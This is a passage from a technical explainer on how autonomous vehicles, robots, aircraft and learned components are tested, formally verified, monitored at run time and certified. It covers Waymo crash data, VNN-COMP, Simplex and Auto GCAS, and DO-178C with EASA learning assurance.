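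Part of the injury reduction comes from the Waymo being empty in nearly half of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, which left fewer people to be hurt. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Beating that average benefits the public, but it doesn't show that the car drives as well as a sober, attentive person.

### What the record cannot settle

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a statistical test. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, or about six fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage. A fleet no better than average would have two or fewer fatal crashes about 6 per cent of the time, so a single crash could decide whether the result looked significant.

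At least one person has died in a crash involving a Waymo. *Data*, an article on Waymo's Phoenix figures, describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell, and died after another car hit them. Few people would blame the Waymo, but Kalra and Paddock's benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault. With one death, the distance their test requires rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

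Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter, examines a claim by Hunter College's transport programme and the campaign group Open Plans that Waymo's rate of serious or fatal crashes is 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. One incident makes up a third of the statistical case, which implies that the claim rests on about three crashes. With so few, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4 through chance alone. Waymo's 95 per cent reduction also rests on about three crashes, so the disagreement probably comes mostly from the choice of benchmark. Professional drivers are a sensible comparison, but Waymo objects that no public data give these drivers' crashes and mileage across a wide range of outcomes.

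All the comparisons leave out freeways. On 17 November 2026 California ordered Waymo to stop driving on them because of an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). The company linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. It had already paused its freeway service in several cities in May to work on the same problem. Its excellent record on surface streets was a poor guide to this problem because that record did not include freeway driving.

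Crash counts also miss dangerous behaviour that happens not to cause a crash. In January 2026 a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt, so the incident adds nothing to the injury figures. The car's safety record also reflects the performance of its remote assistants as well as its software.

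Waymo's crash record pools crashes from many software versions. The company uses this record as a check after deployment and relies on a separate safety case to decide whether to release each version. No other American robotaxi company publishes enough mileage data for outsiders to calculate comparable crash rates.

Zipper (2026), in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, answers that we don't know. That now seems too cautious for injury crashes on the streets where Waymo currently operates, but he is still right about deaths, freeways and other companies. CleanTechnica's *Why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) also argues for patience, although it found the early reductions meaningful.

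### How simulation multiplies tests

In simulation, a developer can run thousands of copies of the driving software at once, faster than real time, and crash simulated cars without hurting anyone. A thousand computers, each simulating driving at a hundred times normal speed, would complete 100,000 simulated hours every hour and reach 3 billion in about three and a half years, so even the airliner target seems feasible.

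A simulation result applies only to the simulated world. If the simulator wrongly makes a dangerous situation harmless, and that situation occurs once in a million real hours, no number of simulated hours can support a claim of one failure per billion hours. The developer would have to know that such situations occur less than once in a billion hours, and learning that from real operation takes about as long as measuring the system's failure rate there directly.

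Simulation helps more with questions that depend on well-understood physics or on particular events. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Road mileage can't yet provide this kind of evidence about deaths, but the results depend on how realistically the simulated cars move and their drivers respond.

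The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends extensive simulation together with "live, virtual, and constructive" testing. Live tests use real people and real equipment, virtual tests use real people and simulated equipment, and constructive tests simulate both. A team can fly one real drone among fifty simulated ones to check its reactions without buying fifty more drones.

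### Deciding whether to trust a simulator

A simulator must itself be verified and validated before its results can count as evidence. The Pentagon's instruction on the subject, DoDI 5000.61, calls for checking the program against the model its developers intended (verification), checking that model against the real world (validation), and accrediting the simulator for a specific purpose. A companion standard, MIL-STD-3022, provides templates for the plans and reports.

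For the cliff robot, verification would include checking that the program calculates stopping distances correctly. At half a metre per second, a robot with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds should stop in 17.5 centimetres. For validation, engineers would drive the real robot on the depot's floor and see whether it stops in that distance. An official might then accredit the simulator for straight approaches on dry floors but not on wet floors, where nobody has measured the braking.

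How much detail the simulator needs depends on what engineers want to test. To check the robot's route planning, they could reduce its sensor to two readings, "floor" and "cliff". That model could never reveal the danger of a plastic sheet over a stairwell, because the engineers would have to decide in advance which reading the sheet produces. To find that danger, they would need to model how different materials reflect sound, and then validate that model as well.

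European Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires a credibility assessment of any simulation used as evidence. The UN's guidelines for validating automated driving take the same approach. Assessors consider five properties: what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, how competently people use it, and whether it suits its purpose. The manufacturer must support its claims with physical tests, and the authority can ask for more.

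Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) compared simulation with track testing in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They simulated a car running Baidu's Apollo software as it met a pedestrian crossing the road, then repeated selected cases on a Californian test track with a real car and a dummy pedestrian. The track result matched the simulation in 62.5 per cent of the cases that were unsafe in simulation and 93.3 per cent of those that were safe.

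The simulator was therefore a good guide to which cases to test on the track. It was a much weaker substitute for track testing, since about one in fifteen cases that were safe in simulation turned out otherwise on the track. The sample was small and covered one kind of encounter, so neither percentage would transfer to another simulator or situation. An approver should expect a comparison like this for each use of the simulator.

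### Choosing scenarios and searching for failures

Most miles, real or simulated, are uneventful. A developer who copies ordinary traffic into a simulator will spend nearly all the computing time on cases the car handles easily.

One remedy is importance sampling, which simulates dangerous events more often than they occur and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose another car cuts in sharply in one encounter out of 10,000, and the software crashes in 1 per cent of those cases. Random simulation would need about a million encounters to produce one crash. If the simulator makes half of all encounters sharp cut-ins, a thousand encounters produce about five crashes. Sharp cut-ins are then 5,000 times more common than in reality, so each crash is counted as 1/5,000 of a crash. The five crashes add up to 0.001 of a crash in a thousand encounters, or one per million.

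In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated drivers to create dangerous situations and reported that this made testing between a thousand and a hundred thousand times faster than ordinary driving. The results can be corrected for the added danger only if the developer knows how common each event is in real traffic. An event left out of the simulation contributes nothing to the safety estimate, however common it is.

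Other methods look for failures without estimating how often they occur. A search program might vary a pedestrian's starting point and speed, keep the changes that bring the car closer to the pedestrian, and continue until it finds a collision. The Department of Defense's methods include adversarial testing and automated boundary searches.

A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret than one that finds a failure, because the search program may have looked in the wrong places or stopped too early. A tester can measure how well the search detects faults by planting known faults in the software and counting how many it finds. If it misses half of them, finding no failures in the real software is only weak evidence that there are none.

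Developers also take scenarios from accident records, recorded driving and expert lists. Accident records are biased towards human mistakes. People rarely crash because they mistake a reflection for a lorry, so these records may contain no such case. The number of combinations is another difficulty, since ten conditions with five possible values each produce almost ten million, without counting intermediate values.

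### What a pass shows about untested cases

Test results support a claim about untested cases only if something connects the two, such as random sampling. If testers draw cases at random from real use, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the machine's future failure rate, though it can't identify the cases in which the machine will fail. Testers can't calculate that bound from a hand-picked list of scenarios, however difficult the scenarios are.

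Knowing how a system works can also justify conclusions about untested cases. Because of the cliff robot's geometry, for instance, the danger grows steadily with the angle, so testing some angles also covers those between them. Software that makes many separate decisions may not behave so smoothly. A learned component can recognise a pedestrian at 20 metres and at 22 and miss the same person at 21. The Department of Defense warns that components whose workings are hidden have unknown performance in untested scenarios.

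Testers can estimate how often they will meet kinds of surprise they haven't yet seen. I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Testers sort surprising events into kinds, then divide the number of kinds that have occurred only once by the total number of events. If a fleet logs 2,000 surprises and 100 of them are the only example of their kind, about 5 per cent of future surprises will be of a kind that nobody has logged. If that share hardly falls as the fleet drives further, more driving will not soon complete the list of kinds.

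The estimate does not measure how severe the unseen events will be, and it is no longer valid when the fleet moves to a new city or onto a freeway. To handle situations that have not been tested or simulated, a developer needs either a proof that covers them or a monitor that can put the machine into a safe state when one occurs.

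## Proving properties in advance and monitoring them in operation

Testers can try only some of the situations that a machine will meet. Formal verification uses mathematics to cover all of them at once, at least within a simplified description of the machine. It usually works like this:

1. Engineers write a model of the system, which sets out the states it can be in and the steps that lead from one state to another.
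2. They state a requirement as a formula in logic.
3. A model checker searches every state that the model can reach. If there are too many states to search, engineers construct a proof instead, usually with software that checks each step.
4. If the requirement fails, the model checker produces a counterexample, which is a sequence of steps ending in the violation.

### Two processes that deadlock

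Suppose the cliff robot runs two processes. The navigator plans the route, and the edge handler reacts to cliffs. Each sometimes needs the map and the motors to itself, so it locks both, does its work and releases them. The navigator locks the map first and then the motors. The edge handler locks the motors first, so that it can brake, and then the map, so that it can record the edge. The model has six reachable states:

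| State | Navigator holds | Edge handler holds | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | nothing | 2, 4 |
| 2 | map | nothing | 3, 6 |
| 3 | map and motors | nothing | 1 |
| 4 | nothing | motors | 5, 6 |
| 5 | nothing | motors and map | 1 |
| 6 | map | motors | none |

The program must never get stuck. In computation tree logic, a common notation for such properties, engineers write this as AG EX true, meaning that on all paths, at every point, there is a possible next state. The model checker finds that state 6 has no next state and reports the path 1, 2, 6. In state 6, the navigator has the map and is waiting for the motors, while the edge handler has the motors and is waiting for the map.

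As with Remote Agent's deadlock, testing could easily miss this one, because it occurs only if the edge handler acts in the brief gap between the navigator's two locks. Making both processes lock the map first fixes the problem. State 6 then disappears, every remaining state has a next state, and the search proves that the model can't deadlock.

Larger models quickly become hard to search. Twenty processes with three states each have about 3.5 billion combinations, and a quantity such as speed has infinitely many values. In these cases, engineers can find a statement that is true at the start and that no permitted step can make false. For the cliff robot, the statement could be that the nearest edge ahead is at least one stopping distance away.

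### What a proof leaves open

The proof about the locks applies to the model, and the real program may differ from it. Leahy and colleagues point out that no one can model unknown aspects of the surroundings. Even if engineers proved that the robot stops before every edge its sensor reports, it would still fall through a dust sheet that reflects sound.

Engineers may also check the wrong property. In the repaired program, the navigator can keep locking and releasing the map and motors forever, so that the edge handler never gets a turn. The robot then drives off the edge even though the program never deadlocks. Engineers must separately check that the edge handler always gets the motors within a set time, and the model checker can't detect that they forgot this property. Published standards don't supply these properties in a usable form. Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was not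 possible to turn written standards into formal specifications that checking tools could use.

### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

A trained neural network is a fixed formula, so engineers can prove statements about its outputs, but the number of cases makes this difficult. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Each unit therefore has two cases, and 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to check one by one.

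Guy Katz and colleagues made the best-known early advance in 2017 with a program called Reluplex. It extended a standard method for solving linear inequalities and split a unit into its two cases only when necessary. They tried it on 45 experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Each network has 300 units, takes five numbers describing the encounter and scores five possible advisories. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. One of the ten properties requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for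 each. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* is now a worked example of verifying these networks in commercial software.

The leading tools now calculate bounds on a network's output and divide the problem when the bounds are too loose. For example, suppose a network computes ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(1 − *x*) for *x* between 0 and 1, and its output must never exceed 1.6. Each term is at most 1, so the first bound is 2, which is too loose to prove the property. If the tool splits the range at 0.5, one term is at most 0.5 and the other at most 1 in each half. The output is therefore at most 1.5, which proves the property. The exact output is always 1, but the proof doesn't require calculating it.

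In VNN-COMP 2026, 13 tools competed on networks of very different sizes:

| Network | Parameters | Input values | Property to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Advisories are sensible in stated encounters |
| Sentence filters for chatbots | 4,000 | 30 | Rewordings of a sentence stay in the same class |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Tiny pixel changes don't alter the class |
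| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Tiny pixel changes don't alter the class |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | Changes to one pixel, several or all don't alter the class |

The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. This 94 per cent success rate doesn't apply to networks in general, because competitors voted on which problems belonged in the main track and some designers had shrunk their networks to make verification feasible. VGG16 accounted for only 18 problems. Many newer models that control robots from camera images and spoken instructions have billions of parameters.

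The tools also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, and one from the winner. They recorded none from the runner-up, Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI model writing most of the code. The true numbers may be higher, because a false claim of proof goes unnoticed if nobody finds a counterexample. The organisers eventually want each tool to supply a proof that others can check, and it would be sensible for approvers to require this too.

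Another problem is that computers round numbers. In the previous year's contest, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another (*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). An approver should therefore ask whether a proof allows for rounding on the hardware that the developer will field.

A proof about a network also doesn't show that the aircraft it advises will stay apart, because that depends on how the aircraft move after each advisory. Sasaki and co-authors describe a separate competition for checking networks together with the moving systems they control.

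### Why "this image contains a pedestrian" is hard to specify

The five inputs to an ACAS Xu network include distances and speeds, so engineers can use them to write a property about aircraft directly. They can't write a property about pedestrians this way when the input is a camera image. The image is a grid of colour values, and developers use a network because nobody has a formula that picks out exactly the grids that show a pedestrian.

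Researchers therefore check a substitute called local robustness. They take an image labelled by a person and try to prove that no small change to its colour values alters the network's answer. One competition problem uses a simplified version of the object detector YOLO on images 52 pixels wide. The property holds if, under any permitted change, at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies the same object with enough confidence.

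Such a proof covers only images that are almost identical to the labelled one. If a pedestrian takes one step to the left, many colour values change by far more than the proof allows. Another set of problems in the competition covers changes caused by real camera movement, but only movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre.

Even this limited guarantee comes with lower accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe networks trained specifically to be easy to verify, which sort small photographs into ten classes. The network with the most provably stable answers classified 83.5 per cent of the test images correctly, but a leading tool could prove for only 66 per cent that the answer would stay the same if each colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. A network trained for changes of up to 8 steps classified 57 per cent correctly, and its answer was provably stable within that range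 for 35 per cent. Ordinary networks classify well over 90 per cent of the same photographs correctly, but without such a guarantee.

A more ambitious approach uses a second network to generate images from a description, such as a vehicle at a given distance. Engineers can then state a property in terms of distance and prove it for every image the generator produces. This avoids the need for the missing definition of a vehicle, but it assumes that the generated images resemble real ones, which testers would have to check separately.

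### Monitoring what nobody can prove

Run-time assurance avoids the need to prove that the complex function is right. It limits what happens when the function is wrong. In the most common design, called Simplex, which dates from the 1990s, a switch connects the machine to one of two controllers. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the parts:

- The complex function normally controls the machine. It can be a neural network, complicated software or even a human pilot.
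- The monitor watches for an approaching violation of a safety limit.
- The backup is a simple controller that engineers have verified, such as one that brakes to a stop.
- The switch passes the commands of one controller or the other to the machine.

The monitor must switch to the backup while the backup can still recover, for example before a robot's wheel goes over an edge. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) gives a way to check this condition. The monitor calculates whether the backup could still keep the machine safe if the complex function stayed in control for one more interval. If it could, the complex function may continue; otherwise, the monitor switches immediately. Under this rule, a machine that starts in a recoverable state always remains in one.

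For example, suppose the cliff robot drives at half a metre per second and its monitor checks ten times a second. The robot can stop in 17.5 centimetres. But the navigation software is unverified, so the monitor has to allow for the worst the software could do before the next check, say accelerating at one metre per second squared. The robot would travel 5.5 centimetres, reach 0.6 metres per second and then need 24 centimetres to stop. The monitor must brake when the edge is 29.5 centimetres from the front wheel, which is within the sensor's reach of 40 centimetres beyond the wheel. If the monitor checked only twice a second, it would have to brake 97.5 centimetres from the edge, which is beyond the sensor's reach.

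A backup can also be too complicated to verify in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, instead check the backup's plans during operation. Before each step, the backup proposes a sequence of commands that should leave the machine safe. If the sequence passes, the system stores it and lets the complex function continue; otherwise, the machine carries out the last stored sequence. In simulations, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s this way without collisions, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. The method still relies on a correct checker and an accurate model of how the aircraft fly.

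### ASTM F3269

The standards body ASTM International turned this design into a recommended practice for aviation, F3269. It first published the practice for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and widened it to aircraft systems generally in 2021. A developer who follows it first defines the hazard, the limit the aircraft must not cross and the conditions in which the protection has to work. The developer then separates the complex function from the parts that constrain it, which are the monitor, the switch and one or more recovery functions. An input manager checks the data the monitor receives.

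The parts that constrain the complex function need assurance that matches the severity of the hazard, while the complex function itself can have less. The developer also has to show that each recovery function works from the point where the monitor hands over control. An aviation authority decides whether to accept F3269 as a way of complying with the rules, and for which aircraft.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

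The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses run-time assurance to protect pilots in operational service. In this case the complex function is usually the pilot, who may become disoriented, fixate on a target or pass out in a hard turn. The system repeatedly predicts the path the fighter would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up, and compares it with a stored terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre itself. According to *Auto-GCAS für F-35*, it returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is safe.

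The designers gave the system three priorities, in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. It therefore waits until an alert pilot would almost certainly have acted already. Acting earlier would leave more margin but would also interrupt legitimate low flying, and pilots who don't trust the system may switch it off.

The Air Force began fielding the system on F-16s in 2014. By about 2021 it credited the system with saving ten aircraft and eleven pilots. Each save depends on a judgement that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, which is easy to accept when the pilot is unconscious and diving at the ground, as a student was over Arizona in 2016. The count leaves out unnecessary activations and crashes that the system failed to prevent, so it shows that the system is useful but not how often it fails.

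Other aircraft don't get the protection automatically. After a Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan asked the US Air Force's chief of staff to speed up installation of the automatic ground collision avoidance system. In July the United States released new flight-control software for both countries to test, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). Testing makes sense even for a system with a good record, because the recovery depends on how the particular aircraft responds to commands. Israel is also buying the system for its F-16s at a cost of tens of millions of dollars, according to וואלה's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026).

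### Learned controllers on the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School modified so that experimental software can fly it. In December 2022, learned controllers flew it for the first time in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In September 2023, one of them flew simulated dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, first in defensive positions, then offensive ones and finally nose to nose. The aircraft came within about 2,000 feet of each other. By then the team had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of software.

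Nobody had to prove before these flights that the learned controllers were correct. The dogfights followed the Air Force's training rules, the aircraft fired no real weapons, and the X-62A had automatic limits that could disconnect the experimental software. Safety pilots on board could also take over at any time, and DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights.

This arrangement let the team change its software quickly without building a new case from scratch for each version, which is probably the greatest advantage of run-time assurance for research. The arrangement doesn't show that the aircraft could have flown safely without the pilots, who were the final backup and could recognise dangers that nobody had specified. An automatic replacement would have to recover from any position in a dogfight, close to another aircraft whose next move it can't control.

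### Whether only the monitor needs certifying

The safety argument for run-time assurance depends on the monitor, the backup, the switch, the sensors, the calculation of when to switch, and the computer on which everything runs. Certification therefore has to cover more than the monitor, although advocates sometimes claim otherwise. Their claim is attractive because a monitor may have a few hundred lines of code, while the complex function may have millions of parameters. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the guarantee holds only if the monitor and backup run correctly in every cycle. If the operating system crashes, or the complex function uses up the processor's time, the protection disappears. Putting the monitor on a separate processor helps.

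A machine with several controllers requires further assumptions. In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), each component's switching rule depends on assumptions about that component's surroundings, including the other components. Someone has to verify that these assumptions are compatible.

The quality of the complex function still affects safety, because monitors sometimes fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor and its backup both fail once in every 10,000 times the robot needs them. If the navigation software heads for an edge once every 100 hours, the robot falls about once in a million hours. If an update makes the software head for an edge every hour, the robot falls about once in 10,000 hours, although the monitor hasn't changed. The developer therefore needs evidence of how often the complex function relies on the monitor.

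A more defensible claim is that the complex function needs less assurance for the hazards that the monitor covers. The cliff robot's monitor does not stop the robot from running into a storekeeper or delivering the wrong part.

### When the backup isn't enough

The cliff robot can stop almost anywhere, but many machines can't. A helicopter whose engine fails close to the ground may have no safe manoeuvre left, and a spacecraft can't pause halfway through a landing. A car that stops in a tunnel may avoid one collision and cause another. In these cases the monitor has to act much earlier, perhaps by preventing the machine from starting the landing or entering the tunnel. If there is no earlier point at which it can act safely, run-time assurance can't provide the guarantee, and the approver has to rely on evidence about the complex function or refuse the task.

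Shared sensors cause a different failure. If the robot's monitor uses the same sound sensor as its navigation software, both get the same false reading from the dust sheet. A small contact wheel on an arm could detect the sheet giving way, though engineers would have to test whether it does so in time. A second sound sensor would be much less useful, because it would probably fail on the same sheet.

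A cautious monitor can also prevent useful work. If the robot has to load parts 25 centimetres from an edge and approaches at half a metre per second, the monitor will always stop it before it gets there. At a tenth of a metre per second, the warning distance falls to 5.5 centimetres and the robot can reach the loading point. Designers can therefore reduce interventions by giving the navigation software the same limits as the monitor. They also need a rule for when the monitor returns control to the navigation software, since a robot that immediately resumes the plan that triggered the stop may start and stop until its battery runs out. An operational test should record how often the monitor intervenes.

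Leahy and colleagues describe a monitor that detects when a vehicle's brakes have become weak but can't determine how the vehicle should respond. The vehicle could brake earlier, stop altogether or drive only in less hazardous conditions. In the cliff robot, weak brakes would also invalidate the monitor's calculation. If braking falls to half its normal strength, the robot needs 47.5 centimetres of warning at its usual speed, more than the sensor can provide. Slowing to about 0.44 metres per second would restore the protection on head-on approaches, but only if the brakes don't get worse. The developer has to choose and verify these responses beforehand, and the right one may depend on whether the robot is carrying a routine delivery or a part that a repair crew urgently needs.

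## Approving components that are learned from data

If no monitor can catch every dangerous mistake, the approver needs evidence about the complex function itself. For conventional aircraft software, engineers produce that evidence by following DO-178C, a standard written jointly by RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe and accepted by authorities in both places. But the standard assumes that people wrote the software from requirements, whereas a neural network gets its behaviour from data.

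### How DO-178C works

Engineers derive high-level software requirements from the requirements for the aircraft system, then derive low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to code from directly. They record the links at every step, so a reviewer can trace any line of code to the requirements behind it and any requirement to the code that meets it.

Testers write tests from the requirements rather than the code, because they might otherwise copy a programmer's misunderstanding into the tests. A tool records which parts of the code run during testing. If some code never runs, the tests may be incomplete, a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there.

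How thorough this coverage must be depends on the assurance level. Suppose a warning must sound when the landing gear is up and the aircraft is below 500 feet:

| Level | Coverage required | Tests that achieve it |
|---|---|---|
| D | None | – |
| C | Every statement runs | Gear up at 400 feet |
| B | Every decision also goes both ways | Add gear up at 600 feet |
| A | Each condition also changes the outcome by itself | Add gear down at 400 feet |

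A faulty program that ignored the gear and sounded the warning on every low approach would pass the tests for levels C and B but fail the extra test at level A.

Coverage also exposes code that no requirement calls for. Suppose a programmer leaves in a switch that silences the warning on the test bench. No requirement mentions the switch, so no test turns it on, and the coverage report shows that its code never ran.

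### Why these checks fail for a neural network

A trained network is a fairly short program and a long list of numbers called weights. The program multiplies its input by the weights, adds up the results and repeats this through several layers. Programmers can develop the program under DO-178C in the usual way, but the weights determine what the network does. Replacing a runway detector's weights with ones trained to recognise boats could leave the code, its links to requirements and its test coverage unchanged.

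Learned components are hard to approve partly because their requirements are hard to write. Specifying what a runway looks like in a camera image is as difficult as specifying what a pedestrian looks like, so developers collect thousands of images and have people mark the runway in each one. These labelled images then serve as much of the specification. If every runway in them is dry, the network may treat dryness as part of being a runway, although nobody wrote that requirement.

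Tracing requirements to individual weights fails because no single weight has a function that an engineer can identify. A reviewer who finds that weight 48,213 is −0.07 can't say which requirement it serves, or whether +0.07 would be a mistake.

Coverage fails as a measure of testing because every input passes through the whole network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can achieve 100 per cent coverage. A developer could reach that figure with one picture of an empty field and still know almost nothing about how the network handles runways.

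A trained network can still be deterministic. Kyle Ford of the avionics company Collins Aerospace told an industry panel that his company freezes a model after training, so that it always gives the same output for the same input (Evans, *Certifying the Future*, 2025). But it is difficult to know what the output will be for inputs that nobody has tried. Bezzecchi and colleagues similarly cite an industry research group's report, AVSI's *AFE 87 Final Report* (2020), for the conclusion that existing assurance methods are not sufficient on their own.

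### Learning assurance and the W

Learning assurance is meant to fill this gap. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines its aim as providing adequate confidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The component must perform as required, including on new or slightly altered inputs.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from requirements to code, and the right side runs up through tests of the parts to tests of the whole. Learning assurance adds another V, which turns the drawing into a W:

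1. The developer works down from the component's requirements, through the data, to training.
2. The developer works up to checks of the trained model on ordinary development computers.
3. The developer works down again to put the model on the aircraft's hardware.
4. The developer works up to tests of the complete system.

The peak in the middle lets the developer reject a poor model before paying for flight hardware. It also provides a reference for comparison with the on-board version.

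A network that finds runways in camera images illustrates what approval involves. Daedalean, which develops machine learning for aircraft, worked with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on such a system as a backup for pilots who lose satellite navigation. The FAA's *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (2021) describes the project. The figures in the following walk-through are invented and do not describe Daedalean's network.

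### From the operating domain to the trained network

The developer first defines the operating domain as paved runways in daylight, without snow, seen from 500 metres to 5 kilometres away on a normal approach. The network must place the runway's corners within five pixels of their true positions in at least 98 per cent of images from this domain.

The developer then collects images and checks that they cover the domain. Four kinds of light, three grades of visibility, five bands of distance and four runway surfaces make 240 combinations. A collection of 24,000 images averages 100 per combination, but it may include no images of pale concrete seen from far away in haze at dawn. Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi company Joby Aviation told the same panel as Ford that proving the data represent the whole domain is hard but manageable.

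The developer must also check the labels. If people have misplaced the corners in 2 per cent of the images, a measured error rate of 1 per cent isn't very reliable.

Next, the developer divides the images into three sets: one to train the network, one to help choose between versions of it, and one for the final test. Consecutive pictures from a camera that takes ten a second are nearly identical. If the developer splits them at random, the final test will contain near-copies of the training images, and a network that has memorised those images will score well. It is safer to keep all the images from some airports out of training and use them for the test.

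The developer trains the model on the ground and then freezes its weights. EASA expects records that let an auditor trace each version of the model back through its training runs to the raw data. A developer can also try to show that the training process reliably produces safe models, but must then qualify the training tools. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the preferred approach is to rely as little as possible on the training environment and concentrate on the fixed model it produces.

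### Measuring the network and bounding its error

Suppose the network misplaces the corners in 100 of the 10,000 images in the final test. If the images are independent, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below about 1.2 per cent, which meets the requirement.

But suppose the images came from 100 approaches, with 100 images each, and all the errors occurred on one approach flown into a low sun. The developer then has, in effect, one failure in 100 trials, and the true failure rate could be as high as about 4.7 per cent, more than twice the limit. With only one failure, the developer would need about 240 approaches to support the 98 per cent figure.

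Developers can also calculate a bound from the training data, without a separate test. Suppose the weights take up *k* bits of memory altogether, so that there are 2ᵏ possible networks, and the developer trains on *n* independent examples. With 95 per cent confidence, the true error rate exceeds the rate on the training data by no more than

√((*k* ln 2 + 3) / 2*n*).

For a small network with 1,000 weights of eight bits each and 10 million examples, the formula allows an extra 1.7 percentage points. For a network with a million such weights and 24,000 examples, it allows more than 1,000 percentage points, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. Mathematicians have found tighter bounds, but for large image networks a test on separate data is usually more informative.

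EASA's guidance nevertheless includes among its objectives a quantified bound on performance with new inputs. EASA also commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, to look for practical ways of meeting the learning-assurance objectives. Airbus Protect, the French national testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the project, and EASA has published the final report.

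To test robustness, the developer changes the images slightly, for example with blur, glare or a dirty lens, and checks that the answers stay within limits. Proof tools like those used on ACAS Xu can help where the inputs are simple. Cofer (2023) reports that analysis with one such tool showed that an experimental collision-avoidance network failed to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. The developer also has to decide what the system should do outside its domain. If the runway is covered in snow, for example, the system should withhold its guidance, and this behaviour has to be tested.

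### Moving the network onto the aircraft

The network that will fly still differs slightly from the one that passes these tests. Training computers typically store each weight to about seven digits, while an aircraft computer may have room for only one byte per weight, which allows 256 values. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart, so rounding can change a weight by up to about 0.004.

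Suppose one unit in the network adds up 1,000 inputs, each equal to 1 and multiplied by its own weight. If every rounding error went in the same direction, the total would be off by almost 4. Random errors mostly cancel, so a typical change is about 0.07. A change this small usually makes no difference, but the network may miss a runway corner that it only just recognised before.

Comparing the average accuracy of two versions of a learned component can miss changes in their output on individual images. Each version could be wrong on 100 of the 10,000 test images, but on different ones, so that the two disagreed on 200. The developer therefore has to compare the versions image by image and examine the disagreements.

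Faults can also arise outside the weights. For example, the aircraft's camera may send its colours in the order blue, green, red when the network was trained on images with red first. The results would be badly wrong even though the weights were identical to the trained ones. This helps explain why Bezzecchi and colleagues hold that engineers can't establish that the deployed model matches the trained one by checking hardware and software separately, and must assess the model once it is part of the larger system. If the developer later changes the on-board hardware, EASA expects an analysis of which checks to repeat.

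The W-shaped process ends with the complete system in flight. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) reports that Daedalean's system detected runways from up to 5 kilometres away, and that the project found the learning-assurance process Daedalean had proposed compatible with the FAA's regulatory framework. This was a research finding, not an approval, and it was not independent because Daedalean took part in the project.

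### The Collins cruise-altitude adviser

An airliner gets lighter as it burns fuel, so its most efficient altitude gradually rises. Wind and temperature also affect it. Collins Aerospace developed a function called Recommended Cruise Level, which suggests an altitude to the pilot. A conventional algorithm can calculate the answer but needs a lot of computation, so Collins used a compact neural network instead.

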